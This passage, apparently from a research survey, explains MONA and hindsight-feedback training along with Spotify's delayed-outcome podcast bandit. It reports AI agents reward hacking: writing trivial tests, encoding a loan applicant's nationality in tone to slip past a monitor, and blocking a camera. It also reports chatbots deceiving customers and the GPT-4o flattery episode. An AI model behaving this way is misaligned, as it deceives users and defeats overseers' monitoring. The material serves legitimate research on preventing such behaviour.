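
r(s_i, a) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) × r(s_j, a_j) ]

The first term is the immediate reward. The sum covers every later step j until the end of the task. MONA drops the sum and maximizes

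r_I(s_i, a) + r_A(s_i, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a written rule or another model, and can do as much research as necessary before making the forecast. But the approval must not depend on what the action led to.

In the earlier example of the summary and index pages, a short-sighted agent chose the summary for its immediate reward of 0.2. If the overseer expects the index to lead to something better and gives it an approval of 0.4, a MONA agent chooses the index. The agent is still short-sighted, and all the planning comes from the overseer.

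This matters most for multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high reward only because at least two steps work together. Suppose an agent first writes an exam and then takes it. Making the exam easy increases its reward only through the marks in the second step. A MONA agent has no incentive to do this because, unlike an ordinary agent, it gets no credit for those marks when it writes the exam.

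Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this claim using a diagram of what influences what. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all the situations and rewards that follow its action, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the action's immediate result and reward, and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent may therefore still try to make a bad action look good to the overseer.

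### Ten copies of an easy test

The first experiment resembled the exam example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, received a programming problem in plain language, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. A separate copy of the model graded the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of those ten tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times.

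One problem was to sort a list of numbers. The ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order. The tests were correct, and its program passed them all by returning the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command also saved eight characters, worth 0.016. The MONA agent's program sorted the list.

The ordinary agent earned a higher measured reward, but the MONA agent's programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both agents received the same grades and differed only in whether the program's reward also counted toward writing the tests.

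But the grades gave the MONA agent no reason to write varied tests either. The variety probably came from habits the model already had, which MONA didn't change. The researchers also had to tell the model it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it was too good at these problems for training to improve it. They believe this subtly affected what it learned.

### Nationality hidden in the tone of a summary

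In the second experiment, the same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The researchers invented the applications so that the applicant's nationality, English or Welsh, always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted the agent to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised any reference to it in the summary. A right decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

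Over five runs per method, ordinary reinforcement learning reached a nearly perfect score, which was possible only by using nationality. MONA made about 70% of decisions correctly, which is roughly the best possible without using nationality. The monitor detected almost nothing with either method, and its average penalties were below 0.002 out of 1.

The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. In its summary of an application from a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it wrote that her narrow margin "needs careful consideration". Switching nationalities in this way greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not affect the MONA agent's.

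The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally made it reward mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid nationality. They suspect the model already avoided the subject before this training. So a developer can't assume that an agent's written reasoning is honest just because no one penalised it.

### A box in front of the camera

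The third experiment used a longer task in a much simpler world. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box falls in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in. The agent gains a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step.

Suppose the agent needs five steps to push in one box, or 15 to block the camera and push in both. The intended plan earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and the hack earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the hack. A MONA agent compares only the next steps:

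| First step | Immediate reward | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the hole, leaving four steps | −0.01 | 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Toward the camera, leaving six steps | −0.01 | 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 | 0.93 |

The approval here is the reward the overseer expects if the agent goes on to push in a single box. The overseer doesn't need to know that the agent can block the camera, because a step toward the camera looks like a detour.

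*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the exact rates, taken from data the original team released. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the task 91.5% of the time and did what the designers intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. When Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always hacked, MONA training made it unlearn the hack, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering one.

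These results used a perfect overseer, whose forecasts came from a program that already solved the task as intended. When the researchers added random errors to the forecasts, the agent often had to plan a few steps ahead itself to perform well. Longer planning generally improved its performance but also made hacking more likely. If the hack required more boxes to block the camera, the agent could safely plan further ahead. In a real task, developers wouldn't know how many steps the simplest hack takes, so they would have to set a cautious limit on planning.

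### What the overseer cannot foresee

A MONA agent can do better than its overseer. If the approval correctly predicts how much reward the overseer would earn by taking over after each action, the agent will earn at least as much as the overseer would alone, because at every step it can pick the action that leaves the overseer in the best position. If the approval instead correctly predicted the reward from the best possible play after each action, the agent would behave optimally.

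An agent trained with MONA won't learn to value an action whose benefits the overseer can't see. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Training on that disapproval would make the agent play worse without preventing any cheating, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. MONA makes sense only when a high measured reward might mean that the agent has cheated.

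In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still notice reward hacks and correct them. Later experiments give some reason to doubt that advice. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* recounts that the AI company Anthropic trained a model in its real coding environments in 2025, and that the model, besides reward hacking, engaged in sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. Preventing the reward hacking was one of three remedies that worked, so developers may have options besides MONA.

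The most direct alternative is to penalise hacks that a monitor detects. In the coding experiments in *Steering RL Training*, penalties reduced hacking more than screening did, but they also hurt coding performance more when the monitor was inaccurate. Some models learned to exploit the monitor's flaws. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, because the hacks that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect.

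### Cheating within one step

MONA does not prevent an undesired action that earns a high reward by itself. For example, a chatbot can get a good rating for a single reply that flatters the user. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that their coding agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. Such programs were long, so the penalty on length outweighed the reward they gained in the end.

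*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that models trained on mathematics have learned to raise their scores by adding correct but unnecessary steps, without getting more answers right. MONA would not prevent this if each unnecessary step earned approval.

Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough that the overseer can judge them and they can't do serious harm. But steps can also be too small to judge out of context. OpenAI warns that each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. An overseer who sees the history of the task has a better chance of noticing where the steps are leading.

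A reader of the blog post asked whether an agent that operates a computer would learn to please its judges and get nothing done. Shah thought the agent would be inefficient but still useful. If it were booking a restaurant table, the overseer might wrongly approve a click on "Menu", but would then approve going back and clicking on "Book". He suggested showing the overseer the page that appears right after each click, which should prevent many such errors at little risk, and said that one step could contain a hundred clicks. He took no position on how such an agent would compare with one trained on outcomes.

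MONA also does not rule out multi-step hacks. Each step of a harmful plan might happen to look best to the overseer, or the agent might have acquired its own goals and pursue them even though training never rewarded it for this.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

The restriction on approval is easy to break by accident. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast in the loan experiment with a simulation. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the score for that decision became the summary's approval. The agent was still short-sighted, but it learned to write summaries whose tone revealed nationality to the frozen model, and the hack returned.

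They rank six ways to produce approval, from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves.
2. The overseer predicts whether it would help if the agent carried on.
3. A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting score.
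5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The first method is very restrictive because the overseer must be able to complete the plan. The researchers expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, since judging a plan is easier than carrying it out. The third is riskier than it looks because traders who noticed the hidden nationality in a loan summary would correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it scored well.

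The same restriction rules out many easy ways to grade steps, including by how often a model's completions succeed and by the labels that TIPS learns from final verdicts. Fan and colleagues themselves warn against treating these labels as the truth when the stakes are high.

Heath made the overseer in the grid world learn what to approve. He trained one classifier to predict the intended behaviour and another to predict the hack, and used the difference between their probabilities as the approval. His best agent never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time.

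Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. His runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and he ran most configurations only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or cause the hack to reappear. The second classifier also needed examples of the hack to learn from, so this overseer relied on information that MONA is supposed to work without.

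## Rating advice before or after its consequences

MONA relies on an overseer who forecasts whether an action will help. That forecast is easiest to distort when the overseer knows only what the agent has told them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in chatbots that give advice. Its remedy, which MONA rules out, is to show raters the result before asking for a rating.

Many chatbots learn from ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that predicts these choices, and train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual assumption, as in the model of Jeon and colleagues, is that people are more likely to pick the answer with the higher value. But the value of advice depends on what happens after someone follows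 it, which a person rating it at the end of the conversation has to predict.

### The cheapest television with 8K resolution

In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the product details:

| Option | Price | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K |
| B | $1,010 | not specified |
| C | $1,438 | 8K |

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K resolution, and the customer chose B. A customer who believes this has good reason to give a high rating. A chatbot trained with the new method recommended C.

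Liang and colleagues call the value that a rater expects at this point the foresight value. In simplified form, it is

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

where s is a possible state of the world, b(s) is the probability the rater gives it after the conversation, and U(s) is how well things would then turn out for the user. The chatbot can raise this sum by giving better advice or by changing b. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. If the customer is 95% sure that B has 8K resolution, its foresight value is 0.9. If the real chance is 30%, its actual value is −0.4.

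The hindsight value replaces b(s) with probabilities from a world model, a program that predicts outcomes. The conversation still affects what the customer buys, but it no longer affects the estimate of how the purchase will turn out. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a simulated customer makes a decision, the world model generates the result, and the rater sees both before giving feedback.

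### What the theorem covers

The theorem in the paper concerns how far ahead the rater can see. If the rater sees N steps after the conversation, the unseen remainder can change the difference in value between two answers by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and each step's reward lies between r_min and r_max. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 when N is 0, 1.1 when N is 20 and 0.05 when N is 50. The rater's choices therefore approach those of someone who could see the whole future. The proof assumes that raters judge what they see by its true value, apart from random errors.

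The argument that simulated results are good enough is separate from that theorem. It is that the world model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, as long as the developers keep the conversation out of the world model's input, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the rater about the product. In the version published in 2026, Liang and colleagues call it crucial that this holds even when the AI's own world model produces the outcomes.

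Independent errors can still do harm. If the world model wrongly predicts that one brand of television never breaks, a chatbot can raise its score without deceiving the rater, by steering customers to that brand.

### Satisfied customers with unsuitable products

The researchers tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each test, the chatbot knew the details of three options and the customer had to ask about them. The chatbots were small Llama models, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the rater and the world model. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons and set aside another 1,200 cases for testing.

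True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature. If the purchase had the feature, true utility was the lowest price of any option with that feature divided by the price paid. In the television example, C scores 1 and A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

The researchers used two training methods. PPO, also used in the Minecraft experiments, repeatedly has the chatbot write new answers and scores them with the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the chatbot directly to fit a fixed set of comparisons. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

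| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated result | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After a result simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought the wrong thing. With immediate feedback, PPO did more damage than DPO, probably because it had more chances to find false claims that the reward model scored highly. In the last row, a less accurate world model still produced a positive result, which supports the argument about simulation.

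Customers were less satisfied with honest advice. With PPO, satisfaction fell from 0.97 to 0.41, or from 4.9 to 3.8 on the original five-point scale. A company that compared the two chatbots by satisfaction alone would have chosen the one that misled its customers.

The results for restaurant and course advice with Llama-3-8B followed the same pattern. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while training on hindsight feedback raised true utility substantially.

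### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, gave each a requirement such as 8K resolution, and let them question one of two DPO-trained chatbots through prewritten replies. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

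| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly differed, so they didn't reveal the difference in regret. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings also did not correlate significantly with true utility. But the "consequence" was a message on a screen a few minutes later. The study shows that people change their ratings when they learn a relevant fact, which is a weaker finding than one about how ratings change after months of living with a purchase.

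In a separate check on the simulated rater, Llama-3.1-70B, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model every time. With only ten scenarios, though, a true agreement rate of 75% would still produce a perfect score about 6% of the time.

The effects of training also reached beyond shopping. The researchers gave the shopping-trained models general tests of truthfulness and privacy:

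| Test | Original Llama-3-8B | After immediate feedback | After hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding false statements, TrustLLM average (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Changing answers to suit the user, TrustLLM (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Refusing to reveal private data, TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Spotting false answers to questions, HaluEval (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

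The model trained on hindsight feedback also did better on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Most of these differences are modest, and its gain over the original model on HaluEval is only 0.01.

Hindsight feedback can miss bad advice when the rater sees only one result. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that only A did. The customer bought A and got adjustable racks, so the result gave them no reason to complain. In most of the experiments, raters learned only about the product the customer bought. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle" hindsight, in which raters receive all the information, and found that it aligned satisfaction with true utility.

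### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with a deployed chatbot. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It thinks the user ratings probably contributed because they can favour agreeable answers. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

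The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI tested the update on a small group of users, and measures such as their ratings and usage were good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and sided with the users. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

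This is consistent with the argument for hindsight feedback but doesn't prove it. OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. People can also rate flattery highly because they enjoy it, even if it doesn't distort any prediction.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, found higher approval ratings for conversations with more potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's output, and some of these users expressed regret. Liang and colleagues would predict this reversal, although people who act on advice may differ in other ways from those who don't.

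### Real consequences take longer

Collecting ratings after advice has had real consequences is slow. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer immediately and again when a related email arrives. For example, someone who asked for travel advice might be asked to rate it again when a booking confirmation arrives.

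In two weeks, eight participants produced 71 pairs of ratings. The two ratings in a pair were an average of 44 hours apart. At that rate, 11,000 pairs would take about 2,500 participant-weeks. Trust changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those 40. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy was no longer in force.

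Even these ratings measured consequences imperfectly. The extension matched emails to conversations by the words they shared, so a matching email didn't prove that the participant had followed the advice. Answering the same questions repeatedly also made one participant more critical of chatbots in general. 44 hours is also far too short to see how advice about a career or a relationship turns out.

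### Sound advice that turned out badly

Suppose a chatbot advises the owner of a broken laptop to try a $100 repair before buying a new laptop for $500. The repair has an 80% chance of working, so the expected cost of trying it first is $100 + 0.2 × $500, or $200, compared with $500 for buying a new laptop right away. The advice is sound, but this repair fails and the owner spends $600. If the owner then gives the advice a bad rating, training on that rating will make the chatbot less likely to suggest repairs.

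One unlucky case does little harm if the ratings are proportionate to the money saved or lost. Out of 100 owners, about 80 would save $400 and 20 would lose $100, so repair would still have a much higher average rating than buying a new laptop. But suppose buying a new laptop gets a rating of 0, a successful repair gets 1 and a failed one gets −5. Repair then averages 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, and the chatbot learns to recommend the new laptop. With these odds, this happens whenever raters punish failure more than four times as strongly as they reward success.

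People judge decisions by their results, even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked students to rate the thinking of a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. A fair roulette wheel decided the gamble. On a scale from −30 to 30, the average rating for choosing the gamble was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

The gamble's average rating, weighted by the odds, is 0.8 × 7.5 − 0.2 × 6.5, or 4.7. Students who read that he took the $200 gave him 9.3 if the gamble would have won and 15.1 if it would have lost, a weighted average of 10.5. A chatbot trained on these ratings would learn to recommend the $200, although the gamble was worth $240 on average. Ordinary caution may explain some of that preference, but it can't explain why students rated the gamble 14 points higher when it won than when it lost, because the decision was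 the same.

In an earlier experiment about medical decisions, Baron and Hershey asked eight participants whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said no, but they had rated decisions higher when the outcome was good. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports that outcomes also influenced ratings when the experiment was repeated with 692 people.

Baron and Hershey point out, however, that the result is fair evidence when the judge doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew. The television's resolution reveals that a claim the customer had no way to check was false. A failed repair can also be informative if the owner doubts the chatbot's figure. If the owner thinks the chance of success was equally likely to be 80% or 40%, a failure raises the probability of the lower figure from 50% to 75%. If the owner knows the chance was 80%, the failure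 is not evidence about the quality of the advice.

Owners may also misremember how likely success had seemed. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, a different use of the word from "hindsight feedback". In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each outcome had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Across all the experiment's events and outcomes, being told that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and people were largely unaware of the effect. The finding may be less robust than its fame suggests, since FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication and two failures.

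AI raters may make these errors too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that language models used as judges may overlook faulty reasoning and check only whether the final result is correct.

The shopping experiments could not reveal outcome bias, because chance played no part in whether a television had 8K resolution. For advice about risks, simulation could have an advantage over real experience. A world model could run the laptop repair 100 times and show the rater about 80 successes and 20 failures, so that one unlucky result didn't decide the rating.

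### The rater's forecast or the measured result

In their paper on MONA, Farquhar and colleagues classify flattery as a single-step hack, which MONA can't prevent, so RLHS and MONA address different failures. But they argue that hindsight feedback can encourage multi-step hacks, citing their loan experiment, where the hack returned once simulated decisions determined the approval. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it is safer to keep foresight feedback and find other ways to prevent single-step hacks.

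In both the loan and shopping experiments, a model writes some text, a simulated reader acts on it, and the result determines the feedback. In the shop, the result was a good measure of what the designers wanted, so steering the customer toward a high score was harmless. In the loan experiment, the best score required using the applicant's nationality, which the designers didn't want. Whether hindsight feedback is safe therefore depends largely on what the measured result leaves out.

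Relying on the rater's forecast is riskier than optimising for results when a chatbot knows facts that the rater doesn't, the advice leads to one decision, and anyone can check the result afterwards. The risk from optimising for results is greater when an agent takes many steps, can interfere with the measurement, or can succeed by means that the measurement doesn't capture. Some tasks, such as managing someone's savings for years, carry both risks, because the agent knows more about the investments than its client does and may also be able to influence the figures the client uses to judge it.

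Liang and colleagues expect hindsight simulation to improve as world models become more accurate, while Farquhar and colleagues expect more capable agents to find strategies that humans can't evaluate. Both could be right, because even if a simulator predicted the results of a harmful strategy perfectly, the rater would still reward the strategy if those results looked good.

The methods can be combined if the rater receives facts instead of results. In the shop, a rater who could read the product list would have caught the false claim about the television before anyone bought it. The list would also have exposed the false claim about the dishwasher, which the result of the purchase did not. MONA allows raters to check facts in this way. However, facts about a product are much easier to supply than facts about how a career or an investment will turn out.

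For such advice, overseers could study the results of past cases to improve their forecasts, then rate new advice without seeing its result. But as with prediction markets, this could lead them to approve a hack because they expect it to score well. Developers could instead keep results out of training and use them only to check whether highly rated advice later turned out well. If they repeatedly chose the model version with the best results, however, they would again be optimising for results, though less intensively than in training. Neither team tested these combinations.

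## Podcast recommendations whose result takes two months

Sometimes a system has to act before a result arrives, even when the arrival time is known exactly. The audio-streaming service Spotify recommends podcasts to keep listeners coming back, and it takes about two months to measure whether they do. Meanwhile, it has to keep recommending shows to other people, and new shows appear all the time.

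*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) defines a podcast show's "stickiness" as the average number of days on which people return to it in the 59 days after first hearing it. The median show in the paper's data scored 3.4 days, with a quarter of shows below 2.6 and a quarter above 4.6. Stickiness varies more within categories than between them, so a show's category does little to predict it. The system therefore has to recommend a new show to some listeners to learn how sticky it is.

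This is a multi-armed bandit problem, with shows in place of slot machines. Recommending a show gives information only about that show, so the system has to divide its recommendations between shows that have done well and shows it knows little about. Its regret is the total stickiness it loses by not always recommending the best show.

Each listening record belongs to one recommendation, so credit assignment is easier here than with a trainer's slightly late button press. The difficulty is that complete results take 60 days to arrive, and a system that waits for them learns nothing in the meantime. It could instead use an early proxy, such as whether people return the day after they discover a show, and ignore everything later. McDonald and colleagues propose forecasting the full result from whatever part of it has arrived.

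### From a week of listening to a forecast

Their method uses a Bayesian filter, which revises a forecast and its uncertainty as data come in:

1. It takes old shows with complete records and calculates the average share of listeners who returned on each day. This curve is called μ.
2. It measures how the shows differ from the curve, and whether a show that does well on day 3 also tends to do well on day 30. These variances and covariances form a table, Σ.
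3. It measures in the same way how listeners to a single show differ from one another. This second table, V, represents noise.
4. A new show starts with μ as its forecast and Σ as its uncertainty. Each further day of listening changes the forecast for every day, including days that no listener has reached.

If z is one listener's record so far, the update is

μ_new = μ + G × (z − μ_seen)

Σ_new = Σ − G × Σ_seen,all

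G = Σ_all,seen × (Σ_seen + V_seen)⁻¹

A table labeled "seen" covers only the days observed so far. G is large if early and later days vary together across shows, and small if individual listeners are noisy. The forecast stickiness is the sum of the daily forecasts.

A simplified example uses only the first week's total. Suppose people return to the average show on 1.0 days in the first week and 3.5 days over the two months. Across shows, the standard deviations are 0.4 and 1.5 days, and the correlation between the two totals is 0.7, which makes their covariance 0.7 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.42. Individual listeners' first-week totals have a variance of 2. If n listeners to a new show return on 1.4 days on average, the forecast becomes

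3.5 + 0.42 / (0.16 + 2/n) × (1.4 − 1.0)

| Listeners observed for a week | Forecast stickiness, in days | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 1.08 |

Adding listeners lowers the standard deviation, but it stays above 1.07 however many there are, because the first week doesn't determine the later ones. Only more days of data can bring it below that. In the Spotify data, with enough listeners, eight days of listening explained 50% of the variation in stickiness between shows, and a month explained 95%.

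### Using the remaining uncertainty

To choose shows from the filter's forecasts, McDonald and colleagues use Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. For each recommendation, the system draws one random value from every show's forecast and picks the show with the highest value.

Suppose the best established show is known to have a stickiness of 5.0. A system that always picked the highest forecast would never recommend the new show, whose forecast after 50 listeners is 4.3. With Thompson sampling, the new show's sampled value exceeds 5.0 in about 29% of draws, so it continues to get listeners. If the forecast is still 4.3 after a month but its standard deviation has fallen to 0.4, that share drops to 4%. If the first 50 listeners had returned on 0.6 days, the forecast after one week would have been 2.7 and the share about 2%.

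The randomness also helps when results are delayed. A fixed rule would recommend the same show to everyone until new data changed its estimates, whereas Thompson sampling spreads recommendations over all the shows that might be best.

### Simulated listeners

McDonald and colleagues tested the options on records from 200 shows they had not used to train the filter. Over 180 simulated days, they compared waiting, the day-two proxy and the forecast with an "oracle" that received each listener's full record immediately. All four used Thompson sampling.

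The system that waited did badly for the first 60 days. The day-two proxy performed about as well as the forecast for a month, but then stopped improving because it had settled on a few shows that brought people back the next day but weren't the best over two months. The forecast came closest to the oracle.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025; not the Zhang team that tested household helpers) is a longer version of the same work and adds a harder test. The system chose among 60 shows, and each day a new show replaced the oldest. Each show was therefore available for only 60 days, and its first complete results came in as it was leaving. Over 340 days, the forecast had less than half the regret of either waiting for complete results or using the day-two proxy. Waiting did no better than the proxy, and perhaps slightly worse.

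The forecast worked because the filter had learned from old shows. When Zhang and colleagues replaced what it had learned with an uninformative starting point, the filter's regret was about the same as that of waiting for the two-month result. As with MERIT-IRL, part of the waiting for outcomes had happened earlier, on other tasks.

They also prove a bound on the expected regret on any given day. Apart from a small rounding error,

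bound with early data = e^(−I) × bound when waiting

where I measures how much the early data reveal about a show's stickiness. If the early data are worthless, I is 0 and nothing is gained. In this model, e^(−I) is the forecast's standard deviation with the early data divided by its standard deviation without them. For the 50 listeners above, that is 1.17/1.5, or 0.78, so the bound falls by 22%. The calculation of I assumes that every earlier listener tried the show, which is optimistic, but the proof allows for the fact that Thompson sampling rarely tries shows that are unlikely to be best.

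### The live test

Spotify then tried the filter on a shelf of podcasts that users had not heard before. Both versions of the system ranked each podcast by

(chance that someone who sees it starts listening) × (expected days of listening afterwards)

The existing version estimated the second factor only from people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, and gave newer shows a fixed default value. The new version used the filter instead. The test ran for two months in a system with hundreds of millions of users. An impression is one appearance of a podcast on someone's screen.

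| Change compared with waiting for full results | Recent shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | +2.15% | −0.02% |
| Discoveries per impression | nearly +30% | slightly lower |
| Days of listening per impression, over 60 days | over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening per impression, over 60 days | over +50% | over +10% |

These are very large effects for a change to a mature product. Spotify later used the method for all its listeners. For recent shows, much of the gain came from more people starting to listen. If discoveries rose by 30% and days of listening by 50%, days per discovery rose by only about 15% (1.5/1.3). Across all shows, people discovered slightly fewer podcasts but returned to them more often.

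The live system ranked shows by their average forecast and did not use Thompson sampling, so the test is evidence for forecasting but not for that way of exploring. The test also had no group that used an early proxy. An earlier Spotify study, *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, found that aiming at long-term results beat aiming at short-term ones.

### When an early signal can stand in for the outcome

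Economists have the same problem when they evaluate a job-training programme whose effects take years to appear. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several early outcomes into one prediction of the late outcome, called the surrogate index, using older data that include both early and late outcomes. The programme's average effect on the index equals its average effect on the late outcome under three conditions.

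The first is that chance, or something researchers can adjust for, decided who received the programme. The other two concern the early signals:

surrogacy: Y ⊥ W | S, X

comparability: Y ⊥ P | S, X

Y is the late outcome, W is whether the person received the programme, S is the set of early signals, and X is what researchers knew about the person beforehand. P is whether the person belongs to the older data or the new experiment. The symbol ⊥ means that, once S and X are known, knowing the second variable does not help predict the first. The older data must also cover the range of early signals seen in the new experiment.

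For podcasts, W is the recommended show. Surrogacy means that similar listeners with the same early record have the same expected later listening, whichever show they were recommended. This could fail for a weekly interview programme and a seven-part story released over seven days, because both could produce the same listening in the first week, but the story would have no episodes left for the second. Comparability means that early listening predicts later listening for new shows just as it did for old ones.

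In a version accepted for publication in 2025, Athey and colleagues checked the method on a Californian programme that raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They learned the index from three other places and treated the later results as unknown.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
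| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |

After six quarters, the programme's effect on employment was nearly twice the long-term effect, because the benefit later faded. The index was close to the long-term effect by then, but its estimate from a single quarter of data had been far too low. Nobody could have known from the early data that six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues prove that the conditions cannot be tested when the late outcome is missing from the experiment, and they recommend building a library of indices that have worked in several studies.

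The podcast filter can tolerate some failure of surrogacy because it keeps updating its forecast after the first week. If nobody returns to the seven-part story in its second week, the forecast falls. Comparability matters more, since both the forecast and its stated uncertainty come from old shows.

### How optimising can break the link

Early and late behaviour can go together among listeners and still point in opposite directions when a system chooses between shows. Suppose an equal number of people try each of two shows:

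| Show | Share who return on day two | Later days, if they returned | Later days, if they didn't | Average later days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 20% | 9 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Cliffhangers | 60% | 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

A system that maximizes day-two return will recommend the cliffhangers, and later listening will be 60% lower than with the interviews. Day-two return still looks like a good proxy, because people who return on day two listen on 4.5 later days on average, compared with 2.8 for those who don't.

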